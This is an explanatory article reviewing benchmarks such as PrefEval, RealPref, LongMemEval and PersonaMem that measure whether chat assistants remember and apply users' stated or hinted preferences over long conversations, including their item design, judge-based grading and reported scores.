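# Benchmarks testing whether language-model assistants honour implicit user preferences over long conversations

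## What is an implicit preference, and how do you test whether an assistant honours it?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many people use one assistant for months and mention in passing what they enjoy, avoid and refuse to buy. Since 2024, several research groups have published benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them) that measure whether an assistant takes such remarks into account when the user later asks for something without repeating them.

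*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these benchmarks, PrefEval, with an example. A user tells the assistant "I don't like jazz", and some time later wants ideas for a trip to New Orleans. The city is known for jazz, so a stock answer will include jazz clubs. An assistant that honours the preference will recommend something else.

A preference here is something a user likes, dislikes or will not accept that is relevant to an answer. It still holds after the conversation has moved on, and the user leaves it to the assistant to notice where it applies.

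"Leave the jazz clubs out of this itinerary" is an instruction. The user says what to do and which task it applies to, so the assistant only has to comply.

An underlying value is the reason behind a preference, and usually behind several. Perhaps this user avoids loud rooms late at night, which would also count against a rock club in Austin but not a jazz museum on a quiet afternoon. Or perhaps improvised music bores them, which would rule out the museum but not the rock club.

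The jazz remark is an explicit preference, because the user says it outright. An implicit preference is one the user never states, so the assistant has to infer it from choices, remarks or reported experiences. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark is called RealPref, gives the example of a user looking for ways to unwind after work. She wonders aloud how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day, and she calls the improvised street dancing she keeps running into the highlight of her week. She never says she dislikes gyms, but few listeners would then recommend one.

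Even when a user states a preference explicitly, the assistant has to work out when it applies. The person asking about New Orleans does not say that their remark about jazz is relevant. An assistant can therefore go wrong in inferring a preference from a hint or in applying it to the current question, and the benchmarks differ in how much weight they give each step.

### The parts of a test item

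Zhao and colleagues write each item as a pair (p, q), where p is the preference and q is the test question. They place the pair in a conversation of m turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. The user states p or hints at it near the start, in a passage called the cue. The cue is followed by filler, which is conversation about other things. The user's last message is q, and the assistant is graded only on whether its reply to q respects p.

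Because p and q stay fixed, the researchers can lengthen the filler and see how the score changes. They measure its length in tokens, the short words or parts of longer words into which a language model splits text. A novel of about 75,000 English words comes to roughly 100,000 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. If the whole conversation fits inside the window, the model still has access to the cue when it answers, so missing text cannot explain a wrong answer.

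Where the filler goes also matters. Guo and colleagues build two histories of about 142,000 tokens each. In one, they scatter the filler among the sessions about the user's life. In the other, they put three quarters of it after those sessions, just before the test question. Comparing the two separates the effect of a long history from the effect of a long gap since the cue.

Most of the headline results come from the zero-shot condition, in which the model gets the conversation and the question, with no worked examples and no hint that a preference is relevant. This condition matters most because it matches how people use assistants.

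The reply can take two main forms. In a free-answer task, the model writes its own response, and a grader decides whether it respects the preference. The grader is usually a second language model working from written criteria (a model judge). In a multiple-choice task, the model picks from a few ready-made replies. In one RealPref item, a user who prefers traditional lodgings to modern hotels asks where to stay in Japan. The options are a sleek hotel in Tokyo, a ryokan (a traditional inn) in Kyoto, a capsule hotel by a railway station and a Western-style hotel with a rooftop bar. Each would be a sensible answer for some users, but only the ryokan matches this user's preference.

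Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they show the model the right answer alongside the wrong ones. With four options, the chance level, or the score expected from blind guessing, is 0.25. Guo and colleagues add a true-or-false version with a chance level of 0.5, in which the user names one option and asks whether it would suit them.

A free-form answer can respect a preference in more than one sense. Suppose a user who has mentioned disliking jazz asks about New Orleans, and the reply recommends the food, the architecture and a river trip without mentioning jazz. PrefEval passes any helpful answer that does not violate the preference, so this reply passes. RealPref's judge scores three qualities separately from 1 to 5. Under its rubric, the reply gets a 4 for alignment, which concerns the content of the advice, but would probably get a 1 for awareness, which concerns whether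 the reply shows any knowledge of the preference. There is a case for both approaches. The awareness score is meant to catch a model that has lost the user's remark entirely and might produce the same list by luck. But a model that remembered the remark could also leave out the jazz clubs without saying so, as a tactful friend would.

### What a pass requires

Zhao and colleagues name four abilities that a model needs in order to do well:

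- Preference inference: working out from the dialogue what the user likes or dislikes, whether or not the user says so.
- Long-context retrieval: finding that information again after many turns about other subjects.
- Preference following: writing an answer that is relevant to the question and fits the preference, once the preference is known.
- Personalization proactiveness: doing all of this without being asked.

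In the jazz example, inferring the preference is trivial and following it is not hard, since New Orleans has plenty to offer besides music. The difficulty lies in retrieval and proactiveness, because the model has to connect a question about travel with an old remark about music without being prompted to do so.

A single score covers all four abilities. If we assume for simplicity that they are independent and each works 90% of the time, the model would pass only about 66% of the items (0.9⁴), and the score would not show which abilities caused the failures. Researchers therefore rerun the same items with some of the difficulty removed. For instance, they may state the preference outright or add a sentence to the question reminding the model to respect what the user said earlier.

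### Why the generic answer has to be wrong

Zhao and colleagues construct the query q so that a generic response would probably violate the preference p. Otherwise, a model that ignored the conversation could still pass.

Guo and colleagues show how easily a question can invalidate the test. In their example, the user prefers companies that allow unlimited sick days. "Which companies have the most generous sick leave policies?" is a bad test question because it contains the preference, and any competent search would answer it. In their replacement, the user is moving to Seattle, is looking for work and asks for a suitable company. Nothing in that request points to sick leave, so the assistant can only get the criterion from the earlier conversation.

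The bad question in the second example reveals the preference less directly. The user prefers traditional lodgings, and the question asks for accommodation while mentioning a wish to "fully immerse" in the local culture. It never uses the word "traditional", but the stated purpose is enough to steer a model towards an inn. The good version says only that the user is planning a vacation to Japan and would like a recommendation.

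Even the good version can't fully separate a reply that honours the preference from a stock answer, which may well list a ryokan next to the hotels because ryokans are a standard tourist suggestion for Japan. RealPref's scale gives an alignment score of 3 when the user prefers one thing over another and the reply offers both. Under yes-or-no grading, the same reply has to be marked as either a pass or a fail.

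The preference must also be hard to guess. A dislike of fast food is a weak test, because assistants tend to recommend healthier meals anyway. Guo and colleagues therefore asked the model that generated their data for preferences that common sense would not predict, including mildly unwholesome ones such as liking late-night fast food or noisy places.

A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let k be the share of items that a model gets right by using the preference, and let g be its success rate on the rest, where it does not use the preference at all. Then

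score = k + (1 − k) × g.

If every generic answer violates the preference, g is zero and the score equals k. If four in ten generic answers happen to suit the user, g is 0.4 and a score of 0.70 means k is only 0.50. The same formula corrects for guessing. A score of 0.70 means k is 0.60 on four-option multiple choice and 0.40 on true-or-false questions. These corrections assume that a model without the preference picks each option equally often. If the right option looks different from the others, g is higher than chance and k is lower than calculated.

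### Where the design came from

The layout of an early cue, long filler and a late question comes from fact-retrieval tests. The best known is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a sentence in a long document of unrelated text and asks the model to retrieve it. Leading models soon did this almost perfectly. However, *Context Rot*, a report by the search-database company Chroma, found that performance became less reliable as the input grew. According to the report, people had often taken the near-perfect scores to mean that models perform equally well however long the input is.

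The question in a needle test also shows the model what to look for. For the New Orleans traveller, the question might be "What kind of music does this user dislike?", and a model could answer it correctly every time and still recommend the jazz clubs. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between needle tests, which only require a model to retrieve the preference, and their own items, which require the model to apply it.

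Tests of conversational memory place the fact to be recalled in a dialogue instead of a document. The first of the two relevant here is LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They had pairs of language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, talk over as many as 32 sessions, and human annotators then corrected the conversations, which average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens. On the project page, Maharana and colleagues sort the questions into five types: those that need a single fact, those that combine several facts, those about time, those that need common sense or world knowledge, and adversarial ones. None of the five is about preferences, and the speakers are two acquaintances rather than a user and an assistant.

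In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised that second point against earlier memory tests in general, and built their own test from conversations between a user and an assistant. It has 500 questions, each with its own history. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long in the standard version and about 1.5 million tokens, spread over 500 sessions, in the longer one. Half of the filler comes from public collections of assistant conversations. The other half is simulated chats about other parts of a user's life, which closely resemble the sessions that hold the cue, so the cue does not stand out.

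The cues in LongMemEval are mostly indirect by design. Wu and colleagues told the model playing the user to mention each fact indirectly while asking for help with something else. For example, a user reveals that they have bought a car by asking about car insurance. Human editors then reworked about 70% of the sessions. In August 2024, the team tried 97 of the questions, with much shorter histories, on two commercial assistants that kept notes about their users. One of them, Coze, often failed to record what the user had mentioned only in passing.

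A LongMemEval question type called "single-session-preference" is the direct precursor of the preference benchmarks. The user reveals something personal in one session and later asks an open question that calls for a personalised answer. No single wording is correct, so the answer key is a short rubric describing the response this user would want. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is given the question, the rubric and the model's response, and replies yes or no. A response can pass without covering every point of the rubric, as long as it "recalls and utilizes the user's personal information correctly". LongMemEval tests whether the answer uses what the user revealed, while PrefEval tests whether the answer goes against it. A generic reply that violates no preference should therefore fail in LongMemEval.

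Wu and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against human experts on 30 preference questions. The judge and the experts agreed on 27 of 30 answers written by GPT-4o and on 29 of 30 written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. On most other question types they agreed on at least 29 of 30, and Wu and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on preference questions to the open-ended replies. Three disagreements are too few to show whether GPT-4o is a worse judge of its own writing.

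Across all question types, GPT-4o scored 0.870 in 2024 when it saw only the sessions that held the evidence, and 0.606 when it had to read the full 115,000 tokens. This drop reflects memory in general and is weak evidence about preferences, which make up a small part of the test. Researchers still use both earlier benchmarks. *ContextFact* (2026), a paper on remembering facts over long conversations, evaluates on LoCoMo and the shorter version of LongMemEval, and counts only 30 preference questions among LongMemEval's 500. If a system passes half of those 30 questions, its score has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank assistants unless they differ greatly.

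## How does the PrefEval benchmark work, and what did it find?

Zhao and colleagues published PrefEval in February 2025 and presented it that year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They tested ten models that were current in 2024. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a test question, spread over 20 topics. Sixteen topics fall under travel, entertainment, lifestyle and shopping, and the other four are learning styles, educational resources, work style and pets. Each pair has three versions that differ in how the user reveals the preference, making 3,000 items in all. Every item can be run as a free-answer or multiple-choice task.

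### Building the items

Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote about 10,000 candidate pairs of preferences and questions. Human labellers, with help from the same model and GPT-4o, then discarded questions that contradicted the preference, already pointed towards it, or lacked a detail needed to answer them, such as the city.

To filter the pairs further, the team put the questions to five models without showing them the conversation, and favoured the pairs whose preferences these blind answers violated most often. This lowers g, the success rate of a model that makes no use of the preference. A model also rated every pair, using 50 examples that people had rated as a guide. It estimated how likely a blind answer was to violate the preference, and whether even a model that knew the preference would need some reasoning to answer well.

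About 3,000 pairs remained, and the team picked roughly 50 per topic by hand. PrefEval is therefore a collection of hard cases. For many everyday requests, the stock answer doesn't conflict with anything the user has said, so a score of 13% doesn't mean that assistants ignore 87% of what users tell them.

### One preference in three versions

One published PrefEval item describes a user with a severe gluten intolerance who strictly avoids restaurants that serve food containing gluten. In every version of the item, the user says they will visit Rome soon and asks for must-try local restaurants. A generic answer will include plenty of pasta and pizza.

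In the stated form, the user simply tells the assistant about the intolerance and the restaurants, in one sentence and one turn.

In one example of the choice form, the user asks for lunch options near the office. The assistant offers a salad bar with many gluten-free choices, a sandwich shop known for its panini, an Italian restaurant with homemade pasta, and a pub that serves burgers and beer. The user picks the salad bar and says the other options "don't work for me". Zhao and colleagues wrote every item of this kind with one option that fits the user's preference and three that violate it, so the user's pick is evidence of that preference.

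The user's choice alone is weak evidence of a gluten-free preference. Someone who passes over panini, pasta and burgers may be avoiding gluten, but may also be cutting down on carbohydrates or want something light. In this item, the preference becomes clear only from the assistant's scripted reply, which calls the salad bar "a great gluten-free choice". The team intended these replies not to restate the preference, but this one nearly does. In two other published examples, the user gives the reason directly, saying that the rejected dishes are too spicy or that they want to avoid peanuts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice does not always identify the preference, but they consider the ambiguity tolerable because the strongest method still scores around 90% in short conversations.

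The third version, called persona-driven, hides the preference in a longer chat of four to eight turns. Each conversation has a randomly chosen persona. In one example, an elementary-school librarian asks for ideas for a reading event, then for children's novels about diversity, then for activities on a trip to a bookshop. Along the way, the librarian mentions liking places with a café that has gluten-free snacks, because of a severe intolerance. The conversation then returns to books.

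The librarian states the intolerance in this version, so "aside form" is a more exact name than "implicit", the label Zhao and colleagues use. The assistant has to notice half a sentence in a conversation about something else, then apply it when the topic changes from café snacks to restaurants in Rome. In the choice form, the assistant has to infer the preference from the user's behaviour, at least where the script does not give the answer away. The two forms can be hard for different reasons, so a single "implicit" score that combines them hides differences in how well an assistant handles each.

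The filler comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between people and 25 language models. The cue is at the beginning of the prompt, except in experiments that test the effect of its position. Ten turns of filler make a prompt of about 3,000 tokens, 70 turns about 23,000, and 300 turns about 100,000. Many different people wrote these chats, so they don't form a competing account of one user's life, as half of the filler in LongMemEval does. If anything, this should make the cue easier to spot.

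### How the judge grades a reply

For free answers, Claude 3 Sonnet serves as the model judge. It answers four yes-or-no questions about each reply, in four separate calls:

- Does the reply violate the preference?
- Does it acknowledge any preference of the user's, right or wrong?
- If it restates a preference, does the restatement differ from what the user said?
- Is the reply helpful, with specific and relevant suggestions?

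Fixed rules then turn the answers into one of four error types.

| The judge's check | Preference-unaware violation | Preference hallucination violation | Inconsistency violation | Unhelpful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the preference? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges a preference? | No | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Misstates it? | – | Yes | No | – |
| Helpful? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

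PrefEval defines preference-following accuracy as the share of replies with none of four errors. For example, a traveller who has mentioned a gluten intolerance might ask where to eat in Rome. A reply that lists places for carbonara without mentioning gluten is a preference-unaware violation. If the reply says "since you love seafood" and recommends the same places, the error is a hallucination, because the model has made up a preference. If it acknowledges the gluten intolerance but still recommends the carbonara, the error is an inconsistency. A reply that only asks what kind of food the user likes is classed as unhelpful.

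PrefEval's violation check allows a reply to include a pasta restaurant if it acknowledges the user's intolerance and explains how to avoid the conflict, for instance by ordering from a gluten-free menu. The helpfulness check is much stricter. A reply fails if it begins by apologising for not remembering the user's preferences, even if good recommendations follow. It also fails if it asks for more information before suggesting anything, although a question about dietary needs might be the most responsible first step for an assistant that has lost track of a user's severe intolerance.

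The rules also have two gaps. The judge's instructions count a reply as a violation if it contradicts the preference without acknowledging it, and as no violation if it acknowledges the preference and explains how to avoid the conflict. A reply that acknowledges the intolerance and then recommends carbonara without explanation fits neither description. This is the inconsistency error, so the judge must classify it without a rule. The other gap is a reply that violates the preference and is also unhelpful, such as an apology for having no memory followed by a list of trattorias. No column of the table covers it, and on a literal reading it would pass, which is surely unintended.

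Neither gap matters much for the zero-shot scores, because nearly all the errors there are of the unaware kind. Both matter more when a prompt pushes the model to talk about preferences. Zhao and colleagues manually checked 200 verdicts and found that 5% were wrong, which is a large error rate relative to scores below 10%.

### Scores without a reminder

For stated preferences, accuracy was around 80% when the question followed almost directly on the remark. With only five turns in between, it had dropped below 30%. The team ran six models on all 20 topics, and their average zero-shot accuracy in percent was:

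| Model | Stated, 10 turns | Stated, 70 turns | Stated, 300 turns | Choice, 10 turns | Aside, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.4 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7 | – | – | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5 | – | – | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 9.8 | – | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15.2 | 11.5 | – | 6.8 | 9.6 |

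Most of the drop in scores occurs within the first ten turns. Ten turns amount to perhaps 2,200 words, which fit easily in the context window of any of these models. Increasing the filler thirtyfold lowers Claude 3 Sonnet's score by only another five points. With 1,000 items, a score near 8% has a margin of error of almost two points either way, so the difference between its results at 70 and 300 turns is within sampling error.

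Zhao and colleagues describe accuracy beyond 30 turns as close to zero for all models. The averages level off at 7% to 12% instead, and luck may account for most of what remains. Recall that score = k + (1 − k) × g, where k is the share of items on which the model uses the preference. The score can never be lower than g, so the 8.1% that Claude 3 Sonnet earned at 300 turns is also the most that g can have been. Suppose that all of it was luck, and that luck contributed equally at 10 turns. Then

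k = (0.134 − 0.081) / (1 − 0.081) ≈ 0.06.

On that assumption, the model followed a plainly stated preference in about 6% of items after ten turns of unrelated conversation.

The differences between topics support the reading that some passes are accidental. At 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet still scored 22% on educational resources and 21% on pets, but less than 2% on travel activities and on fashion. In one pet item, a user with a phobia of birds asks for a good interactive pet for an apartment. An assistant can pass by suggesting a cat, without taking the phobia into account. A request for fashionable spring dresses from a user who never wears floral patterns is much harder to satisfy by accident.

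The team tested the other four models, which were newer and cost more to run, only on the restaurant topic. With 10 turns of filler, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored 7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early example of models that reason in writing before they answer, scored 50%, but fell to 14% at 300 turns. The restaurant scores move in steps of 1/56, which implies 56 questions, so o1-preview went from 28 correct answers to 8, a far larger drop than chance would produce. Gemini's change from 7% to 9% between 10 and 300 turns amounts to one question. GPT-4o's score at 300 turns is doubtful because the appendix lists it as 5% but also notes that the team skipped the run to save money.

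Zhao and colleagues warn that comparing o1-preview with the other models may be unfair because it uses extra computation on each reply. But it is probably the most informative of the ten models for a reader in 2026, because many leading models now also reason before they answer. The results from this one model on 56 questions suggest, but can't establish, that reasoning helps a model connect an old remark with a new question, and that in 2024 this benefit mostly disappeared in long conversations.

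The restaurant topic is also harder than most. All six models in the table scored lower on restaurants than on average, and Mistral 7B scored 3.6% on restaurants compared with 17.4% on average. The four newer models might well have scored higher across all 20 topics.

The best-known claim from Zhao and colleagues' paper, made in the abstract, is that zero-shot accuracy was below 10% at 10 turns for most of the models they evaluated. This is wrong for stated preferences averaged over all topics, where the six models' averages range from 9.7% to 17.4% and only Llama 3 8B is under 10%. The claim is right for the restaurant topic, where eight of the ten models are below 10%, and for the choice form (all six models) and the aside form (five of six). When the three forms are averaged together, four of the six models fall below 10%. The claim therefore holds for the benchmark as a whole, but quoting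 it as a finding about preferences that users state outright makes the models look somewhat worse than they were.

### How much the form of the preference matters

Without help, all three forms score so low that comparing them reveals little. Zhao and colleagues therefore made the comparison with a reminder sentence added after the question. The effect on the scores is enormous. Claude 3 Sonnet went from 13.4% to 99.0% on stated preferences at 10 turns, so whatever kept it from using the remark, it had not lost the text. With the reminder in place, accuracy in percent at 10, 70 and 300 turns was:

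| Model | Stated | Choice | Aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.0 / 86.8 / 54.9 | 90.6 / 76.9 / 54.5 | 93.2 / 66.1 / 55.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.7 / 48.3 / 31.8 | 80.0 / 46.9 / 37.2 | 61.0 / 30.2 / 28.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.5 / – / – | 67.3 / – / – | 57.3 / – / – |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.7 / – / – | 49.6 / – / – | 21.4 / – / – |
| Mistral 7B | 89.6 / 46.2 / – | 68.7 / 41.7 / – | 72.2 / 40.3 / – |
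| Mixtral 8x7B | 93.4 / 80.0 / – | 75.6 / 68.8 / – | 84.9 / 71.7 / – |

In short conversations, scores depend considerably on the form in which the user reveals a preference. Llama 3 8B scored 27 points lower on the aside form than on the stated form, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 31 points lower. Claude 3 Sonnet, the strongest of the six models, dropped only 6 points. Zhao and colleagues observe that the Claude and Llama models do worse on the aside form, while the Mistral models do worse on the choice form. The averages mostly fit this pattern, except for Claude 3 Sonnet at 10 turns. Larger models did not always do better, as Llama 3 70B scored far below Llama 3 8B in every column.

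At 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet scored about 55% on all three forms, with differences well within the margin of error. Its score on stated preferences was 44 points lower than in the 10-turn test, so the longer conversation reduced its accuracy much more than indirect phrasing did. Claude 3 Haiku did best on the choice form, at 37%, and worse when the user had stated the preference outright, possibly because the choice exchange is longer and has many words related to the topic, which gives the model more to find.

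The way a user reveals a preference can still matter in longer conversations. At 70 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 86.8% on stated preferences and 66.1% on preferences revealed in asides, a much wider gap than at 10 turns. If conversation length and the form of the preference affected scores independently, the aside score would be the same fraction of the stated score at every length. That fraction is 0.94 at 10 turns, which predicts aside scores of 82% at 70 turns and 52% at 300. The observed scores are 66% and 56%. Scores for the two forms may converge at 300 turns because the preferences a model still follows at that length are especially striking, and it picks them up however the user reveals them. This is a guess, and the data cannot confirm it with only two models tested at this length.

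### The multiple-choice version

PrefEval's multiple-choice task also has four options, and scores on it are much higher. With stated preferences and about 3,000 tokens of context, the six models scored between 42% and 74% zero-shot, or about 23% to 65% after correction for guessing. The same models scored 10% to 17% when they wrote their own answers.

The options themselves probably account for much of the difference. When the choice is between four makeup primers and one is silicone-free, the list mentions the property the user cared about. As Zhao and colleagues describe the task, the user also asks for the option that fits their preference, which partly reminds the assistant that they have one.

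Across models, methods and lengths, the two tasks correlate at 0.73, and Zhao and colleagues recommend multiple choice as an easier-to-run stand-in for the free-answer task. Conditions that are hard in one task tend to be hard in the other, but the scores are not interchangeable. A model that scores 60% on multiple choice may follow the preference in only a small fraction of the replies it writes itself, which are what users get.

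### What newer models score

A newer model's result can be compared with these figures only if the test used the same form of preference, type of task and length of filler, and gave the model no reminder or outside memory. Few later results meet all these conditions. The project's leaderboard, as copied on Ecosyste.ms' *PrefEval Benchmark* page, ranks the same ten models on the restaurant topic and includes nothing later than 2024.

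Recent papers can also report results for older models. *PREF* (2025), a paper on evaluating personalised text, gives zero-shot scores of 27% for Llama 3 8B, 34% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024. The scores, which the paper credits to Zhao and colleagues, are for multiple-choice questions with implicit preferences. Chance is 25%, so Llama 3 8B did barely better than guessing. Its 6% on free answers comes from a different test format, so the 27% is not an improvement on it.

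The most direct sign of progress comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), which used PrefEval as one of four tests of a training method. Alibaba's small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 44.7% before the training and 75.4% after it, as graded by a model judge and averaged over the three forms. The first score is the one to compare with those of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, models of similar size, which averaged 12.0% and 7.3% over the same forms at 10 turns zero-shot.

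With about ten turns of filler, that would make the newer model roughly four to six times as successful as its predecessors. With less filler, much of the gain could disappear, because the 2024 models lost more than 50 points within the first five turns. Ong and colleagues scored the model on only a held-out subset of the 3,000 items.

Any such comparison can also mislead because Zhao and colleagues picked items for which the generic answers of five models then available tended to violate the preference. A newer model's generic answers may be different. If it habitually adds that several of the restaurants it recommends in Rome have gluten-free menus, it will pass more items without remembering anything. Running the new model on the questions without the conversation would show how large this effect is.

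*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used PrefEval with 50 turns of filler. Given the full history, Qwen2.5-7B, another 2024 model, scored 32.4% on explicit preferences and 25.9% on implicit ones. How good these scores are depends on whether the model wrote free answers or chose from four options. For free answers, they would be well above any score the 2024 models got at that distance. Mistral 7B scored 9.8% at 70 turns on explicit preferences and under 8% on the two other forms. On a four-option test, 25.9% would be about what random guessing gives.

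Han and colleagues also tested memory systems, which take notes about the user while reading through the history and then answer from those notes. Two of these ran on models from 2025. Mem-α, on the small model Qwen3-4B, scored 75.7% on explicit preferences and 63.1% on implicit ones, and MemSkill, on the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B, scored 82.6% and 68.4%. Although the user gives no hint, these aren't zero-shot results in PrefEval's sense, because software built to record what matters about a user works rather like a standing reminder. All nine set-ups in the study did worse on implicit preferences than on explicit ones, by between 6.5 and 19.8 points, and the system with the best scores had the largest gap.

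The closest evidence on the leading assistants comes from a different benchmark, RealPref. Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both of which reason before they answer, on RealPref's items and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade their free-form answers by RealPref's criteria. Because the items and criteria aren't PrefEval's, the scores can't be added to PrefEval's series. Updating PrefEval directly would take little work, since its items and testing scripts are public. Running just the 56 restaurant questions on a current model at 10 and 300 turns would show whether it loses track of a stated preference as o1-preview did.

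## What happens when users hint at a preference instead of stating it?

PrefEval calls two of its three preference forms implicit, but Guo and colleagues object that users in both forms still put the preference into words. In the persona-driven form, a user asks for a "gluten-free snack due to my severe intolerance". Guo and colleagues would class this as an explicit preference mentioned in a conversation about something else. In the choice form, a user rejects some suggestions and explains why, for instance that the documentaries "don't really interest me". They regard this as a straightforward statement of what the user wants and why.

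The objection holds for most of PrefEval's published examples, so the benchmark's scores are weak evidence about whether a model can infer a preference that the user doesn't express in any sentence.

Hints differ in how much they leave to the assistant. RealPref has a user who finds gym workouts monotonous and would rather dance. She could reveal this in at least seven ways, listed here from the most direct to the least:

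- Direct statement: she says that she avoids gym workouts because they bore her.
- Passing mention: she asks for cheap weekend activities, and a few messages later says she has never been into gym routines.
- Reaction: she rejects the assistant's weekly gym plan, rejects the revised plan, and accepts one with dance nights in it.
- Trace in other material: she asks the assistant to polish an email in which she swaps a gym session with a friend for a salsa evening.
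- Figurative remark: she wonders how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day.
- Experience over time: she is willing to try the gym, later reports that she can't stick with it, and later still has joined a dance group.
- Background detail: she never mentions exercise, but dancing shoes lie in the corner of several photos she shares.

Guo and colleagues use the direct, passing, figurative and experience versions. The other three illustrate designs from other benchmarks. The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a preference can be easier to infer from a blunt email than from a subtle joke.

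### Preferences that users state and later revise

A user can state a preference plainly and then change their mind. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) built the PersonaMem benchmark around this problem in *Know Me, Respond to Me*. In their opening example, a user says "I like pizza", later discovers a gluten allergy, and mentions starting to explore gluten-free options. When the user next asks for food recommendations, both remarks are in the history but only the later one still applies. Most cues in PersonaMem are direct statements or passing mentions, so the difficulty is working out which one is current.

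The team took 20 short character sketches from PersonaHub, a public collection, and had GPT-4o expand each into a biography with dated events, preferences, and changes in those preferences with reasons. GPT-4o then turned each stretch of a life into a chatbot session on one of 15 topics, such as therapy or travel planning. Sessions on different topics can be arranged in many valid orders, so the team could assemble more than 180 conversation histories from 20 lives. Each history has 10, 20 or 60 sessions, or about 32,000, 128,000 or one million tokens respectively. Because the histories share people and sessions, the roughly 6,000 questions provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

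Each question comes with four prewritten replies. One fits the user's current situation, and the others rely on outdated or irrelevant information. The team removed questions that a model could answer without the history. Three annotators then checked 90 question-and-reply pairs and agreed in 90% of cases that the reply marked as correct was the best.

Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on the 128,000-token histories. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 shared the top score of 52%, or 36% after correction for guessing. The average was 43%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last at 26%, one point above chance. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question:

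| What the right reply does | Average of 15 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls why a preference changed | 72% | 84% |
| Recounts how a preference changed over time | 62% | 73% |
| Recalls a fact the user shared | 46% | 65% |
| Acknowledges the user's latest preference | 43% | 59% |
| Recommends something that fits the current preference | 43% | 57% |
| Applies what it knows about the user to a new kind of task | 36% | 54% |
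| Suggests something the user has not mentioned before | 18% | 28% |

The models were better at recounting a user's change of mind than at acting on it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a question about the whole sequence of changes leads the model to work through each one in turn. The replies may also help, since a reply that describes two changes of mind has more details to check against the history.

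The average score for new suggestions is below the 25% expected from guessing. The correct reply there is something absent from the history, so a model that favours whichever option echoes the history will repeatedly choose the wrong one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 9% on acknowledging the latest preference, which is also too low to come from guessing, so something about the wrong replies must have led the model to choose them.

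The team also ran a version in which the model never sees the four replies together. It calculates how probable the model finds each reply r, given the history C and the question q, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer:

score(r) = (1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | C, q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the reply, and dividing by their number T keeps long replies from losing merely because they are long. Jiang and colleagues call this the generative setting. Guo and colleagues object that it is still a multiple-choice test in practice, because the model only ranks four prewritten texts. The test also needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies seldom release, so Jiang and colleagues could run it only on three open models, using the shortest histories. The same types of question were hard for those models.

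### Preferences that users reveal through complaints

A user who rejects a draft reveals something about what they want without describing it. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses such reactions as cues and ties each preference to a context. In its main example, a researcher asks an assistant to help refine a paper. For a paper with Dr. Chen, the researcher wants the text to focus on classical methods because the two have disagreed in the past. For a paper with Dr. Park, who argued for computational methods, the researcher wants to embrace those methods. An assistant that had noted only "prefers classical methods" would focus the second paper on the wrong methods.

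Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated most of the data. In each session, one model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The simulated user opens with a request that names the context, such as the co-author. It then scores the reply from 1 to 10 against a preference hidden from the assistant, and describes what is wrong with the reply without stating the preference. The exchange continues until a reply scores 10, by which point the session contains several complaints and one full example of a reply that meets the preference.

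A test item consists of eight earlier sessions, about 8,200 tokens in total, and a new request. The 756 items fall evenly into three types. In a consistent item, at least one earlier session has the same context and the same preference as the new request. A contrastive item adds a session in which the user has the opposite preference in a different context, as with Dr. Chen and Dr. Park. In a changing item, the user had the opposite preference in the same context before changing their mind.

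The model must write down the preference that applies to the new request and write a reply that satisfies it. To score the written preference, GPT-4o breaks both it and the true preference into checklists of single requirements, then compares the lists and gives each requirement 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Precision is the average score over the model's list and measures how much of what the model attributed to the user was right. Recall is the average score over the true list and measures how much of the true preference the model found.

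For example, one preference in CUPID is that instructions must break complex procedures into numbered micro-steps, with verification points after each major section. Suppose this becomes three requirements: very small steps, numbering, and a check after each section. A model might infer that the user wants numbered steps, a friendly tone, short sentences and some checks along the way. The numbering is a full match and the checks are a partial one, so precision is 1.5/4, or 38%, and recall is 1.5/3, or 50%. A model can raise recall by listing everything the user might want, but precision will fall. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are high.

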